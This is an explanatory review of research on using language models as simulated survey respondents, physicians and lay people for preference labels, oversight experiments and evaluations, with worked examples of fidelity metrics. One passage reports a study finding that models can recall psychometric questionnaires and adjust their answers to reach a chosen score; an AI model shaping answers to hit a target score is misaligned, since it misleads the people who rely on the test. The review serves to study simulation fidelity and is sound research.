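# Can language models simulate experts as faithfully as lay people for preference and oversight data?

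## What does it mean to simulate an expert or a lay person?

A simulated respondent is a language model set up to answer as a particular person, or a member of a particular group, would. Political scientists proposed such respondents in 2022 as a cheap way to try out surveys. AI developers, who train and test their systems on very large numbers of human judgments, have another use for them. The people whose judgments developers value most, such as physicians and lawyers, are scarce and expensive, and a simulated physician would ease that problem if it answered as physicians do. It would also have to answer differently from a simulated patient, since otherwise both would only be giving the model's own opinion.

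In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults on a large campus in Bangalore three pairs of medical chatbot conversations. In each pair, one chatbot followed clinical guidelines and the other over-prescribed. In one pair, both chatbots diagnosed a 35-year-old man with a common cold and recommended rest, fluids and steam inhalation. The first added paracetamol if his fever rose above 100°F, while the second added five days of antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus. The other two pairs were about a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Fifty-four participants chose the over-prescribing chatbot in at least two of the three pairs, too slim a majority to rule out an even split. But 72% of those whose education had ended by grade 12 preferred it, compared with 36% of those with a degree. Only two participants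 preferred the other chatbot because antibiotics are unsuitable for viral infections.

Suppose a developer gives the two conversations about the cold to a language model and asks it to rank them once as a physician would and once as a patient from that campus would. (Raghunath and colleagues did not run this test, and the physicians who helped write the treatments did not rank them.) Physicians may well rank the guideline answer first, but only asking them would settle it. Raghunath and colleagues cite a survey in which up to 88% of doctors reported prescribing antibiotics for viral infections, though a doctor who prescribes them in a crowded clinic might still rank them lower on paper. The patient's ranking is difficult for a different reason, because the model has to make the medically worse choice about as often as such patients do.

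Experts and lay people can also differ in whether they see a difference between answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate three commercial chatbots' answers to 30 medical questions from an internet forum. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the chatbots, while the lay ratings were favourable to all three. Part of this contrast may come from the questions they were asked, since the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated ease of understanding, trust and usefulness for action. The researchers also describe the two groups as generally aligned. Still, a faithful simulation of a lay rater may sometimes have to show no preference between answers that a physician would rate differently.

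### How researchers make a simulated respondent

The simplest way to simulate someone is a persona prompt, which describes the person whose answers the model is to give ("You are a 40-year old Hispanic man"). Even one label can matter a good deal. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of a European survey in which adding the respondent's country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that a demographic label may lead a model to write about the group, or to give stereotyped answers, instead of answering as its members would.

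A richer prompt includes things the real person has said. In one project that Anthis and colleagues describe, researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and put the transcripts into the prompts. The simulated respondents then predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. A prompt can also use a person's past survey answers instead of an interview. The most thorough method is fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters by training it further on human answers. Another team fine-tuned an open model on data from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted behaviour better than existing cognitive models.

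The richer methods still require experts' time, which was the original problem. An interview takes an hour of a physician's time, and a fine-tuning dataset takes many hours. The two studies of simulated physicians discussed below used only persona prompts. Whichever method researchers use, they must also choose a model, a degree of randomness, how much demographic detail to include and how to present the answer scale. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines whether those four choices lead to different results from the same simulation.

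Choosing a model includes choosing between a base model and an instruction-tuned one. A base model has learned only to predict text. Given the opening of an interview with a retired farmer, it continues the way such interviews usually do, including their mistakes. An instruction-tuned model, such as a familiar chatbot, is a base model trained further to be a helpful assistant, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Anthis and colleagues argue that this further training can make a model worse at simulating people, because it rewards agreeable and confident answers, and real people's answers are often neither. They also attribute some of the sameness in simulated answers to next-word prediction itself, so using a base model may not fix the problem.

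Language models' answers can vary less than people's. In one game, each player names a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gets 20 more for naming a number exactly one below the opponent's. People's choices range widely, with a median of 17, but the language models in a study cited by Anthis and colleagues almost always chose 19 or 20.

### From silicon samples to a crowd that knew too much

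The method in its present form goes back to *Out of One, Many*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022). They turned each real respondent's answers to the American National Election Studies into a short first-person backstory, then had the base version of GPT-3 complete a sentence about how that person had voted. The simulated Republican share was 39.1% for 2012 (40.4% among the real respondents), 43.2% for 2016 (47.7%) and 47.2% for 2020 (41.2%). Simulated and real votes correlated at 0.90 or above in each year and at 0.65 or above in almost every subgroup, except independents, where correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Argyle and colleagues called the result a "silicon sample" and its match to human patterns "algorithmic fidelity".

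The backstories stated each person's party and ideology, which largely predict how an American votes, and the simulation failed for the group whose votes are hardest to predict from party. Being a physician predicts which of two decent medical answers someone will prefer much less well than being a strong Republican predicts their vote.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, moved from surveys to experiments, varying little more than the names of the simulated participants. Three classic findings replicated. In their version of Milgram's obedience study, for example, 75 of 100 simulated participants gave electric shocks to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. The fourth finding, the wisdom of crowds, relies on people making scattered guesses at facts they do not know, and it did not replicate. Asked for the melting point of aluminium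 in degrees Celsius, real people gave a median of 240, and the middle half of their guesses spanned 532 degrees. The prompt told the model that participants could look nothing up and should guess if unsure. With text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned descendant of GPT-3, the median was 660, which is correct, and the middle half of the guesses were identical.

Aher and colleagues named this the hyper-accuracy distortion. It was stronger in larger and more heavily tuned models. They suspected that the tuning caused it, but OpenAI had not published enough about the models to confirm this. Weaker models were no better as simulators, and one gave a median guess of 6 degrees, an error unlike those people make.

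Later results have been mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a review of 25 studies that found good matches for some outcomes but distorted portrayals of groups in others. Even with GPT-5.4, a newer model, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found meaningful divergence from the human samples.

### Competence and fidelity

The aluminium question shows the difference between competence and fidelity. Competence is how often simulated answers are correct, and fidelity is how closely they match the answers of the real people being simulated, right or wrong. On that question, the simulated crowd had perfect competence but very little fidelity.

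The gap between simulated and real people is easy to see with lay people, because everyone expects them to get things wrong or have no answer. In one item from *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), real respondents most often chose "I don't know", while the simulated patient preferred the advice to avoid strenuous exercise. We call it competence leakage when a simulated novice uses knowledge or reasoning that the real person would lack.

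When a model simulates experts, its competence is often hard to distinguish from faithful simulation. If nearly all physicians would answer a question correctly, a model that answers correctly matches them without simulating anybody, so a test made of such questions will overstate how faithful the simulation is. The difference shows on questions where experts err or disagree. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) described a comparison in which physicians wrote answers to health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the answers of the model GPT-5.5 Instant higher, and found that it missed warning signs less often than the physicians had. That is strong evidence of competence, but a faithful simulation of the physicians who wrote the answers would have had to miss some of the warning signs they missed.

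Neither competence nor realism is better in general. Jessica, writing on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, gives the examples of a person who wants a negotiating agent to be more rational than they are and a company that wants realism when it studies what its customers value. A developer who only wants medically correct labels needs competence but not realism. It is a mistake, though, to check a model only for accuracy and then present its output as what physicians or patients prefer.

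### What developers want simulated people for

One use of simulation is to supply preference labels for training. A preference label records which of two answers a rater thinks is better. Developers train a reward model on many such labels so that it can score new answers, then use those scores to train another model. The annotator pool is the group from which a developer hires raters, whether crowdworkers or screened specialists. If a model supplies the labels "as a physician", its mistakes about physicians can pass into the reward model and then into the model it helps train.

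Oversight research uses simulated people to test whether a person can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, for instance by judging a debate between two models. Simulating the supervisor lets researchers run many more trials. But these experiments study the human supervisor's limits, so competence leakage, where the simulation shows knowledge or skill that the person lacks, would make the supervision look better than it is.

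Evaluations need people to use a system and people to grade its output, and language models can stand in for both. A simulated user can play a patient who describes symptoms to a chatbot, leaving out what a real patient would leave out. An LLM judge replaces the human grader. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) assigned nine models the role of expert medical evaluator and had each rate five answers to each of 3,800 questions, using the criteria a physician panel had used.

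Simulating experts is tempting because experts are expensive. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 model responses. By comparison, Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on GPT-3 for their entire first study. Experts also disagree with one another, and *AI Consilium* (2026) cites this variability, along with expense, as the reason automated grading of medical answers is attractive. It still keeps physicians as the primary reference and recommends checking an LLM judge against them separately for each criterion. As Jessica notes, one has to collect enough human results to know whether a simulation is any good. For experts, those are the expensive results the simulation was supposed to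 replace, so the saving is smaller than it looks.

### A group's average, its spread, or one person

A simulation can aim at the average answer of a group, the spread of answers within it, or the answers of one individual, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. For example, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, started from a 2017 survey in which 137 primary-care physicians said which preventive services, such as screening or advice on diet, they would discuss with two hypothetical patients in a long visit and in a short one. They then gave each of seven models 137 physician personas, matched to the real group by sex, age, experience, working hours and type of practice.

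On average, the models ranked the services much as the physicians did, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order. But the simulated physicians disagreed with one another much less than real ones did. For the first patient's short visit, the typical standard deviation on the five-point scale was 0.55 among simulated physicians and 1.39 among real ones. Real physicians were split on lifestyle advice in the short visits, and 38% gave it a high priority, compared with only 8.8% of the personas. Despite showing less disagreement, four of the seven models beat the physicians on life-years gained per service chosen in three of the four scenarios. Avnat and colleagues told every persona to reason from the guidelines in force in May 2017, which may have narrowed the answers.

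Clinical dilemmas with no correct answer test simulation separately from competence. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 such dilemmas to 25 physicians, and in 24 cases neither option won more than 70% of the panel. They also asked 12 models to advise as an experienced physician, ten times per case. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and its rare variation was unrelated to where the physicians disagreed. A real physician might be just as consistent if asked ten times, so this does not prove that the models simulate one doctor badly. But asking one persona repeatedly is no substitute for a panel, and the narrow spread in the preventive-care study suggests that varying the demographic details does not fix this by itself.

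A specific individual is the hardest target to simulate. Argyle and colleagues said explicitly that their method did not imply that a model could do this, and the best individual results mentioned above required interviewing each participant for an hour or more. How closely a simulation must match individuals depends on its use. The average may be enough if a developer wants to learn which of two answers most physicians prefer. A reward model needs the spread if it should also reflect how contested the preference is. An evaluation with simulated patients also needs the spread, including confused and mistaken patients, because a medical chatbot is most likely to fail them. An oversight experiment may need something close to a specific individual, because whether a bad answer gets through can depend on what a particular supervisor doesn't know.

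## How can one tell whether a simulation keeps experts and lay people apart?

Suppose that 40% of experts and 70% of lay people approve of a chatbot's answer. A developer tries two ways of simulating them. In simulation A, 54% of the simulated experts and 56% of the simulated lay people approve. In simulation B, the figures are 20% and 90%. If the groups are of equal size, the overall approval rate is 55% among the real people and in both simulations, so a developer who checks only the overall rate will find no error in either simulation.

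The share of the difference recovered is the simulated gap between two groups divided by the real gap, which here is 30 points. A faithful simulation would recover 100%. Simulation A has a gap of 2 points and recovers 7%, so the groups collapse almost completely toward the average. Simulation B has a gap of 70 points and recovers 233%, so it exaggerates how much experts and lay people disagree. A negative share would mean that the simulation reversed the groups.

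Simulation A's overall rate is right because its errors cancel, with the rate 14 points too high for experts and 14 points too low for lay people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that a small average error does not make estimates reliable when the errors depend on a person's group. They cite a computer simulation in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, yet an estimate based on those labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

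Counting how often simulated answers match those of real individuals can also mislead. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) shows that the best way to guess a stranger's opinion is always to name the most common one. In the example, guessing that every lay person approves is right 70% of the time. A faithful simulation, in which 70% of lay people approve, matches a randomly chosen lay person only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Scoring by matches therefore favours a simulation in which every lay person approves and every expert disapproves, which makes the gap between the two groups 100 points instead of 30.

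The share of the difference recovered can also mislead. If the real approval rates are 40% and 70%, a simulation that gives 10% and 40% recovers the whole gap but is 30 points too low for both groups. When the real gap is small, small errors can produce very large shares. For example, a simulated gap of 6 points is 300% of a real gap of 2 points. Reporting the approval rates alongside the share is safer.

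A correlation across many questions also doesn't show whether a simulation keeps gaps at their real size. If a simulation shrank every gap to 7% of its real size, the simulated and real gaps would still correlate perfectly. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, used GPT-4.1 to predict how Baltimore-area residents would answer 22 new survey questions. The model's ranking of the questions by the difference between Black and White residents matched the real ranking fairly well when it took account of which group answered higher (a correlation of 0.68), but not when it used only the size of the difference (−0.05).

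### Differences within groups and between them

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much answers differ. It is the sum of a within-group part and a between-group part. The within-group part is the average of the variance among experts and the variance among lay people, and the between-group part reflects how far each group's average lies from the overall average. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, the example works out as follows.

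| | Experts approving | Lay people approving | Share of the difference recovered | Within-group variance | Between-group variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 70% | 100% | 0.2250 | 0.0225 |
| Simulation A | 54% | 56% | 7% | 0.2474 | 0.0001 |
| Simulation B | 20% | 90% | 233% | 0.1250 | 0.1225 |

The two parts add up to 0.2475 in every row, so the total variance reveals the problem no better than the overall rate does. The between-group part is too small when the simulation collapses the differences between groups and too large when it exaggerates them. On a yes/no question, the within-group part must then change in the opposite direction. On a rating scale, it can change independently, and members of a group can be too similar whatever the gap between groups, as the simulated physicians were in Avnat and colleagues' study.

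A simulation can exaggerate the gap between groups and understate the variation within them at the same time. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) used three models to simulate respondents to three American surveys. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.39 to 2.23 times the real one, while the standard deviation within each party was 0.41 to 0.91 times the human figure. As a result, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance as it does among real people. A study that reports only total spread can miss this, because a gap that is too wide partly makes up for groups that are too uniform. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the simulated standard deviation was typically 0.49 times the human one in one dataset and 0.63 times in another. One can tell from those figures that the answers varied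 too little, but not whether the missing variation lay between groups or within them.

Adding randomness can raise the variation within a group to the right level without reproducing its cause. Real people mostly give the same answer when asked again, so their disagreement reflects lasting differences between them. Bang and colleagues found that common ways of varying simulated answers, such as raising the model's randomness setting, made each simulated person inconsistent. With one model, a simulated person's answers to the same question on two occasions agreed at only 33% to 59% of the human level. A developer can check for this by asking every simulated respondent the same question twice.

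The spread of simulated answers also depends on how researchers ask for them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, had models divide 1,000 hypothetical members of a group among the possible answers. They found too much disagreement within groups, whereas Bang and colleagues found too little. The method may explain part of this difference, because a chatbot may correctly state that a group is split 60 to 40 and still not produce that split when it answers as one member at a time, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) indicates.

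### Comparing whole distributions

When a question has more than two answers, as many do, researchers compare the full distributions. The simplest measure is total variation, the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares choosing each option. For the experts in simulation A, the differences are 14 points each on approval and disapproval, so the total variation is 0.14. For the experts in simulation B, it is 0.20.

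The same measure can express how far a group differs from the population. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give the example of a survey question about worrying over paying bills. Among Americans in general, 34% worried a lot, 40% a little and 26% not at all. Among those earning at least $100,000, the figures were 12%, 43% and 45%, a total variation of 0.22. GPT-4o-mini's simulated high earners differed from the population in the right direction, but by 0.55, or 250% of the real difference. On a question about job worries, Hispanic respondents differed from the population by 0.23, but the same model gave them exactly the population's answers, recovering 0% of the difference. The average of the two shares is 125%, which looks almost faithful, so researchers should report the share for each question before averaging.

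Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with the midpoint between them and averages the two results. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. It stays small for errors that matter in practice. The divergence between simulated and real experts is 0.014 in simulation A and 0.035 in simulation B. Some papers subtract the divergence from 1 and call the result similarity, which would give these two failed simulations scores of 0.986 and 0.965.

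*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could reproduce a published survey of 20 security practitioners. The models looked close to the practitioners on Jensen-Shannon similarity, but most were far off on a chi-square measure. The chi-square measure divides each squared error by the share of real people who chose the option, so errors on rare answers count heavily. If 1% of practitioners choose an option and the model predicts 10%, the error adds 0.81 to the total. The same nine-point error on an option that half of them choose adds only 0.016.

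*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 20 datasets of human answers, instead compares a model with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share. Its score is 100 × (1 − the model's total variation ÷ the uniform guess's total variation). A perfect simulation scores 100, one as accurate as the uniform guess scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. The best of the 45 models tested scored 40.8. In the example, a 50–50 guess is 20 points off for lay people and simulation A is 14 points off, so simulation A scores 30. For experts, the guess is only 10 points off and simulation A is again 14 points off, so it scores −40.

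Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average error over a whole dataset, which would be 15 points here, to avoid dividing by very small numbers. Simulation A then scores 7 for each group and simulation B scores −33. Both have lost the real difference between experts and lay people, but simulation A, which nearly erased it, scores higher. A developer who chooses between simulations by such a score alone may therefore pick the more collapsed one.

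### The human ceiling and small expert samples

Even a perfect simulation would not match a survey exactly, because two samples of real people from the same group would also differ. The human ceiling is the agreement between two such samples. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a comparison of how people and models understand abstract concepts, estimates it as the correlation between the ratings that two independent panels of equal size give the same material. Researchers with only one sample can split it at random into two halves and compare them.

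Bafna and colleagues split their 1,161 real respondents into halves 1,000 times. Each time, they ranked the 22 questions by the gap between two groups' answers, once in each half, and correlated the rankings. The correlation between the halves serves as a ceiling for the model, whose predictions were also correlated with a half-sample. For city and county residents, the halves correlated at 0.88 and the model's predictions at 0.82. For people in full-time work and unemployed people, the halves correlated at only 0.55, probably in part because the survey reached just 51 unemployed people. The model's 0.51 was close to that ceiling. For conservatives and liberals, the ceiling was 0.35, because the two groups barely differed on everyday matters such as opening windows, and the model's correlation was 0.03.

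Expert samples are usually small, which limits every claim about simulated experts. In the example at the start, with 100 experts and 100 lay people, the standard error of the 30-point gap is about 7 points, so the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 43 points. That is precise enough to reject both simulation A, with its gap of 2 points, and simulation B, with its gap of 70. With six people in each group, the standard error is about 27 points and the plausible range is roughly −24 to 84. This range includes both simulated gaps, as well as negative gaps, which would mean that experts approve more often than lay people. Narrowing the range to 10 points either side of the estimate takes about 173 people per group.

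Giarimpampa and colleagues' test of simulated individuals had six real experts, who worked in security operations centres and disagreed widely with one another. The five physicians and ten lay people in Afolabi and colleagues' study of medical chatbots would give a standard error of about 26 points on a question like the one in the example. Asking each person many questions helps, but less than recruiting more people, because a physician who is unusual on one question is likely to be unusual on others.

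Small samples can also produce false findings. Rennard and Xypolopoulos split real groups from a large American survey panel into random halves. The halves differed by a total variation of 0.079 when a single trait defined the group and by 0.147 when three traits did, because those groups were smaller. This noise in the human data made unusual combinations such as Republican atheists seem the hardest to simulate. The measured error for that group was 0.277, but noise accounted for 0.099 of it, and the remaining 0.178 was below the average for more typical groups. Likewise, a study with 25 physicians and 1,000 patients could easily conclude that physicians are harder to simulate, when their real answers were only measured less precisely.

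Researchers can at least avoid adding noise. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) simulates about 100 respondents per question but estimates the human answers from the full surveys. Hu and colleagues tested specific groups only on the five of their datasets that had enough participants, and they did not test combinations of traits.

### Which questions to include

A test needs questions on which experts and lay people really disagree. If 90% of both groups approve of an answer, a model that ignores the persona prompt can match both. Hu and colleagues therefore chose the questions for their group tests from those on which real groups differed most. When samples are small, however, some of the largest measured gaps are partly due to chance, so a faithful simulation would seem to recover too little of the difference. Choosing the questions with one half of the human sample and scoring the simulation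 against the other half can avoid this problem.

The difference between experts and lay people also depends on the experts' field. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), psychologists and biomedical researchers thought that scientific conclusions applied less broadly than lay people did, while experts from other fields did not differ significantly from lay people. A simulation that gave all experts the narrower reading would exaggerate the difference between lay people and experts from those other fields.

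Some questions on which experts and lay people agree are still useful, because they reveal whether the simulation invents differences between the groups. The test also needs questions on which experts are divided or mistaken, to show whether the model simulates experts faithfully or just answers correctly.

Measured fidelity can also be too high if a model saw a survey's published results during training, because it may repeat them without being able to predict anything new. This is especially likely with widely used questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four of them and found that models could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. Yet Hullman and colleagues, drawing on a review of 53 studies that compared models with human subjects, report that only one tested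 models on new scenarios.

A simulation can also look accurate overall on familiar questions while being inaccurate for subgroups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* reports that simulated answers were about 4 points off on approval of Donald Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly, and much further off on new questions. Even on Trump's approval, the average error for subgroups was more than 10 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) also found weaknesses at the subgroup level when they compared 18 models with a large election survey.

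One can test directly whether a model has memorized a questionnaire. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a test in which 37 models were prompted to reproduce the published Lithuanian wording of a questionnaire from memory, and 22 never came close. Memory of that wording therefore did not explain the models' scores, although they might have seen the English version.

Questions that postdate a model's training give stronger evidence. Bafna and colleagues registered their predictions in July 2026, before the survey began, using a model released in April 2025, so the model could not have seen the answers. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in an earlier survey, but excluding them barely changed most results. For experts, Giarimpampa and colleagues used an annual survey of security professionals from 2017 to 2025 and found no drop in accuracy on surveys conducted after the models' training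 ended. But the models matched the professionals poorly in every year, so there was little accuracy that memorization could explain.

### Checks that need few human answers

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes checks that a developer can use to rule out a bad simulation before paying for experts. In the study, models answered as a man, a woman and an average person, rating on a six-point scale how harmful various claims might be to particular groups.

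The weak test is whether the average person's rating lies between the men's and the women's. If simulated men give a claim 2 and simulated women give it 4, a rating of 5 from the average person fails the test. The strong test is whether one fixed mixture of men and women, such as half and half, can account for the average person's ratings of all the claims on a topic. Of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, only 12 passed the weak test on at least 80% of claims, and only 19 passed the strong test.

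The strong test would be more demanding when applied to experts and lay people, because the correct proportion of each group is known in advance. Physicians, for example, are a very small part of the population, so a simulated average adult should answer almost exactly as a simulated lay person does.

Passing these tests shows only that the simulated answers are consistent with one another. Simulations A and B would both pass if their average person approved 55% of the time, and so would a simulation that swapped the experts' answers with the lay people's. A failure can also be hard to interpret. In simulation A the two groups are only 2 points apart, so chance alone could push the average person's approval rate outside the range between them. Some of the failures Neumann and colleagues found may have happened this way, since the newer models they tested tended to make the differences between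 men and women too small.

They also compared the simulated gaps with what people familiar with the subject would expect. Men and women should agree about a claim such as "A circle is round" and differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. Fine-tuning one model on human ratings of 40 claims made it pass every check on the size of the gaps, but also made the simulation less coherent, lowering its result on the weak test from 44% to 19%.

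Developers' expectations are a less reliable guide for judging simulated experts than simulated lay people. For instance, a developer who assumes that physicians reject antibiotics for a cold might discard a faithful simulation in which some accept them.

Another inexpensive check is to change the persona and the model separately and see which affects the answers more. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) did this with 12 combinations of model and expert persona, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels from the same model playing different experts agreed at about 0.68 to 0.90, while labels from different models playing the same expert agreed at only 0.48 to 0.64. The labels therefore depended more on the model than on the expert persona. Whether 0.68 to 0.90 is too much agreement depends on how much the real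 experts agree with one another, which can only be measured from their own labels.

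## Do simulated populations collapse toward an average respondent?

If simulated physicians all answer alike, the cause may be that language models make every group too uniform, rather than anything specific to physicians. Simulations of the general public are the baseline for judging this, because large surveys have recorded how people of many kinds actually answer.

The broadest evidence comes from SimBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues that scores 45 models on a scale where a uniform guess gets 0 and a perfect simulation gets 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. In the model families tested at several sizes, each doubling in size added roughly the same number of points. Letting a model reason before answering barely changed scores,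 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with reasoning (39.5) than without it.

More competent models also tended to simulate people better. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, but only at 0.48 with scores in competition mathematics. But even the best models often did worse than the uniform guess on conspiracy beliefs and ratings of jokes. They did fairly well on ordinary survey questions about attitudes and less well on choices between gambles.

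On the same questions, models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when simulating a specific group than when simulating the whole population. The average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups, 2.6 for levels of education and 1.2 for men and women. These were questions on which groups differ most, so the drop on a typical question is probably smaller. A drop could mean either that the model ignored the group or that it exaggerated how the group differs.

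### Predicting the effects of experiments

The strongest evidence in favour of simulation comes from survey experiments. Researchers show randomly chosen participants different texts, such as two messages about a policy, and measure the treatment effect, which is the difference between the average answers. In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer after seeing each text, then calculated the effects from those answers. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters.

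The *Nature* version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was again strong, and about as good as pooling many people's forecasts. It remained high for experiments whose results were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone does not explain it. In 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

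GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that the simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The model's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

Newer models can also forecast effects without simulating anyone. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models to forecast 889 effects from 39 papers released after the models' training-data or knowledge cutoffs. Among effects that could be compared across papers, half of the best model's forecasts were within 0.054 standard deviations of the real effect. The average error was 0.093, so some forecasts missed by much more. The forecasts were still substantially better than assuming either no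 effect or the average effect found in the other papers. However, these results measure forecasting skill and are not evidence that the models can faithfully simulate any particular person.

A simulation can predict average effects well and still miss the differences between groups, because many of its errors cancel when one condition is subtracted from the other. In the earlier example, 40% of experts and 70% of lay people approve of a chatbot's answer. Suppose that adding an explanation raises approval by 10 points in both groups, to 50% and 80%. Simulation A, which started at 54% and 56%, might move to 64% and 66%. It would then predict the effect exactly, because each group's error is the same before and after the change. But its gap between experts and lay people would still be 2 points instead of 30, because it overestimates experts' approval and underestimates lay people's, and those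 errors don't cancel when the groups are compared.

A simulation can get the average effect right while getting the effect on every group wrong. If an explanation raised approval by 20 points among lay people and had no effect on experts, the average effect across two groups of equal size would be 10 points. A simulation that raised everyone's approval by 10 points would match that average.

Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions were broadly accurate across demographic groups, though somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. A model could achieve this by predicting nearly the same effects for everyone, as long as the messages that persuade one group also tend to persuade the others. Simulation is therefore more promising for helping developers choose which of several explanations to test first than for finding out whether physicians and patients want different ones.

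### Personas that matter too little or too much

If a simulation is faithful to different groups, describing the group should change the answers in the right direction and by the right amount. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) tested this in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, using 29 studies that organizations had run on a user-research platform. In 78 tasks, 2,073 participants had chosen which of several designs they preferred, for instance for an app. In the main simulation, GPT-4.1 received the designs and a description of the whole audience, and produced answers for 20 participants at a time. Its answers differed significantly from the real ones in 44% of the tasks, and it picked the participants' favourite in 53%.

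Removing the description of the audience made almost no difference, with significant errors in 46% of the tasks. But the descriptions may have added little information to begin with. Where a study had no particular target audience, Kuric and colleagues filled in the description with general statistics on age, education and personality, most of which a model might assume anyway. A sample of 78 tasks may also be too small to detect a modest benefit from the descriptions. Using the newer GPT-5.2 reduced the share of tasks with significant errors to 38%, which was not a significant improvement. All three researchers work at UXtweak, which runs the platform and so has an interest in showing that companies need real participants.

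Simulating one participant at a time was much worse, with significant errors in 91% of the tasks. Kuric and colleagues measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and 1 when all options are equally popular. Real participants averaged 0.86. GPT-4.1 overstated their disagreement when it answered for the whole audience (0.93) and greatly understated it when it answered as one person at a time (0.28).

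In other studies, the persona changed the answers a lot, often wrongly. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American survey that asked whether they liked each of 17 kinds of music. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each respondent's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural residence. Real respondents liked 24% of the genres on average, while simulated respondents liked 40% to 46%, depending on the model. About half of the real respondents liked classic rock, compared with 96% of those simulated by GPT-4.1.

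Ma and colleagues also estimated how much women differed from men, and white respondents from others, when their other characteristics were the same. The table below adds their estimate of the simulations' error, pooled across the three models, to each real gap.

| Music and groups compared | Real gap (points) | Simulated gap (points) | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadway musicals, women minus men | 10.7 | 56.0 | 523% |
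| Gospel, women minus men | 9.7 | 9.4 | 97% |
| Country, women minus men | 5.4 | 0.8 | 15% |
| Bluegrass, white minus other respondents | 12.2 | 49.9 | 409% |
| Gospel, white minus other respondents | −12.9 | −6.1 | 47% |
| Pop, white minus other respondents | 7.5 | −16.5 | −220% |

The models exaggerated the link between women and Broadway and nearly erased the less stereotypical link between women and country music. Pop music was more popular among non-white respondents in the simulations, but the reverse was true among real respondents. Simulated people with higher incomes were more likely to enjoy classical music, while income made almost no difference among real respondents. No single correction, such as doubling every simulated gap, could fix all these errors.

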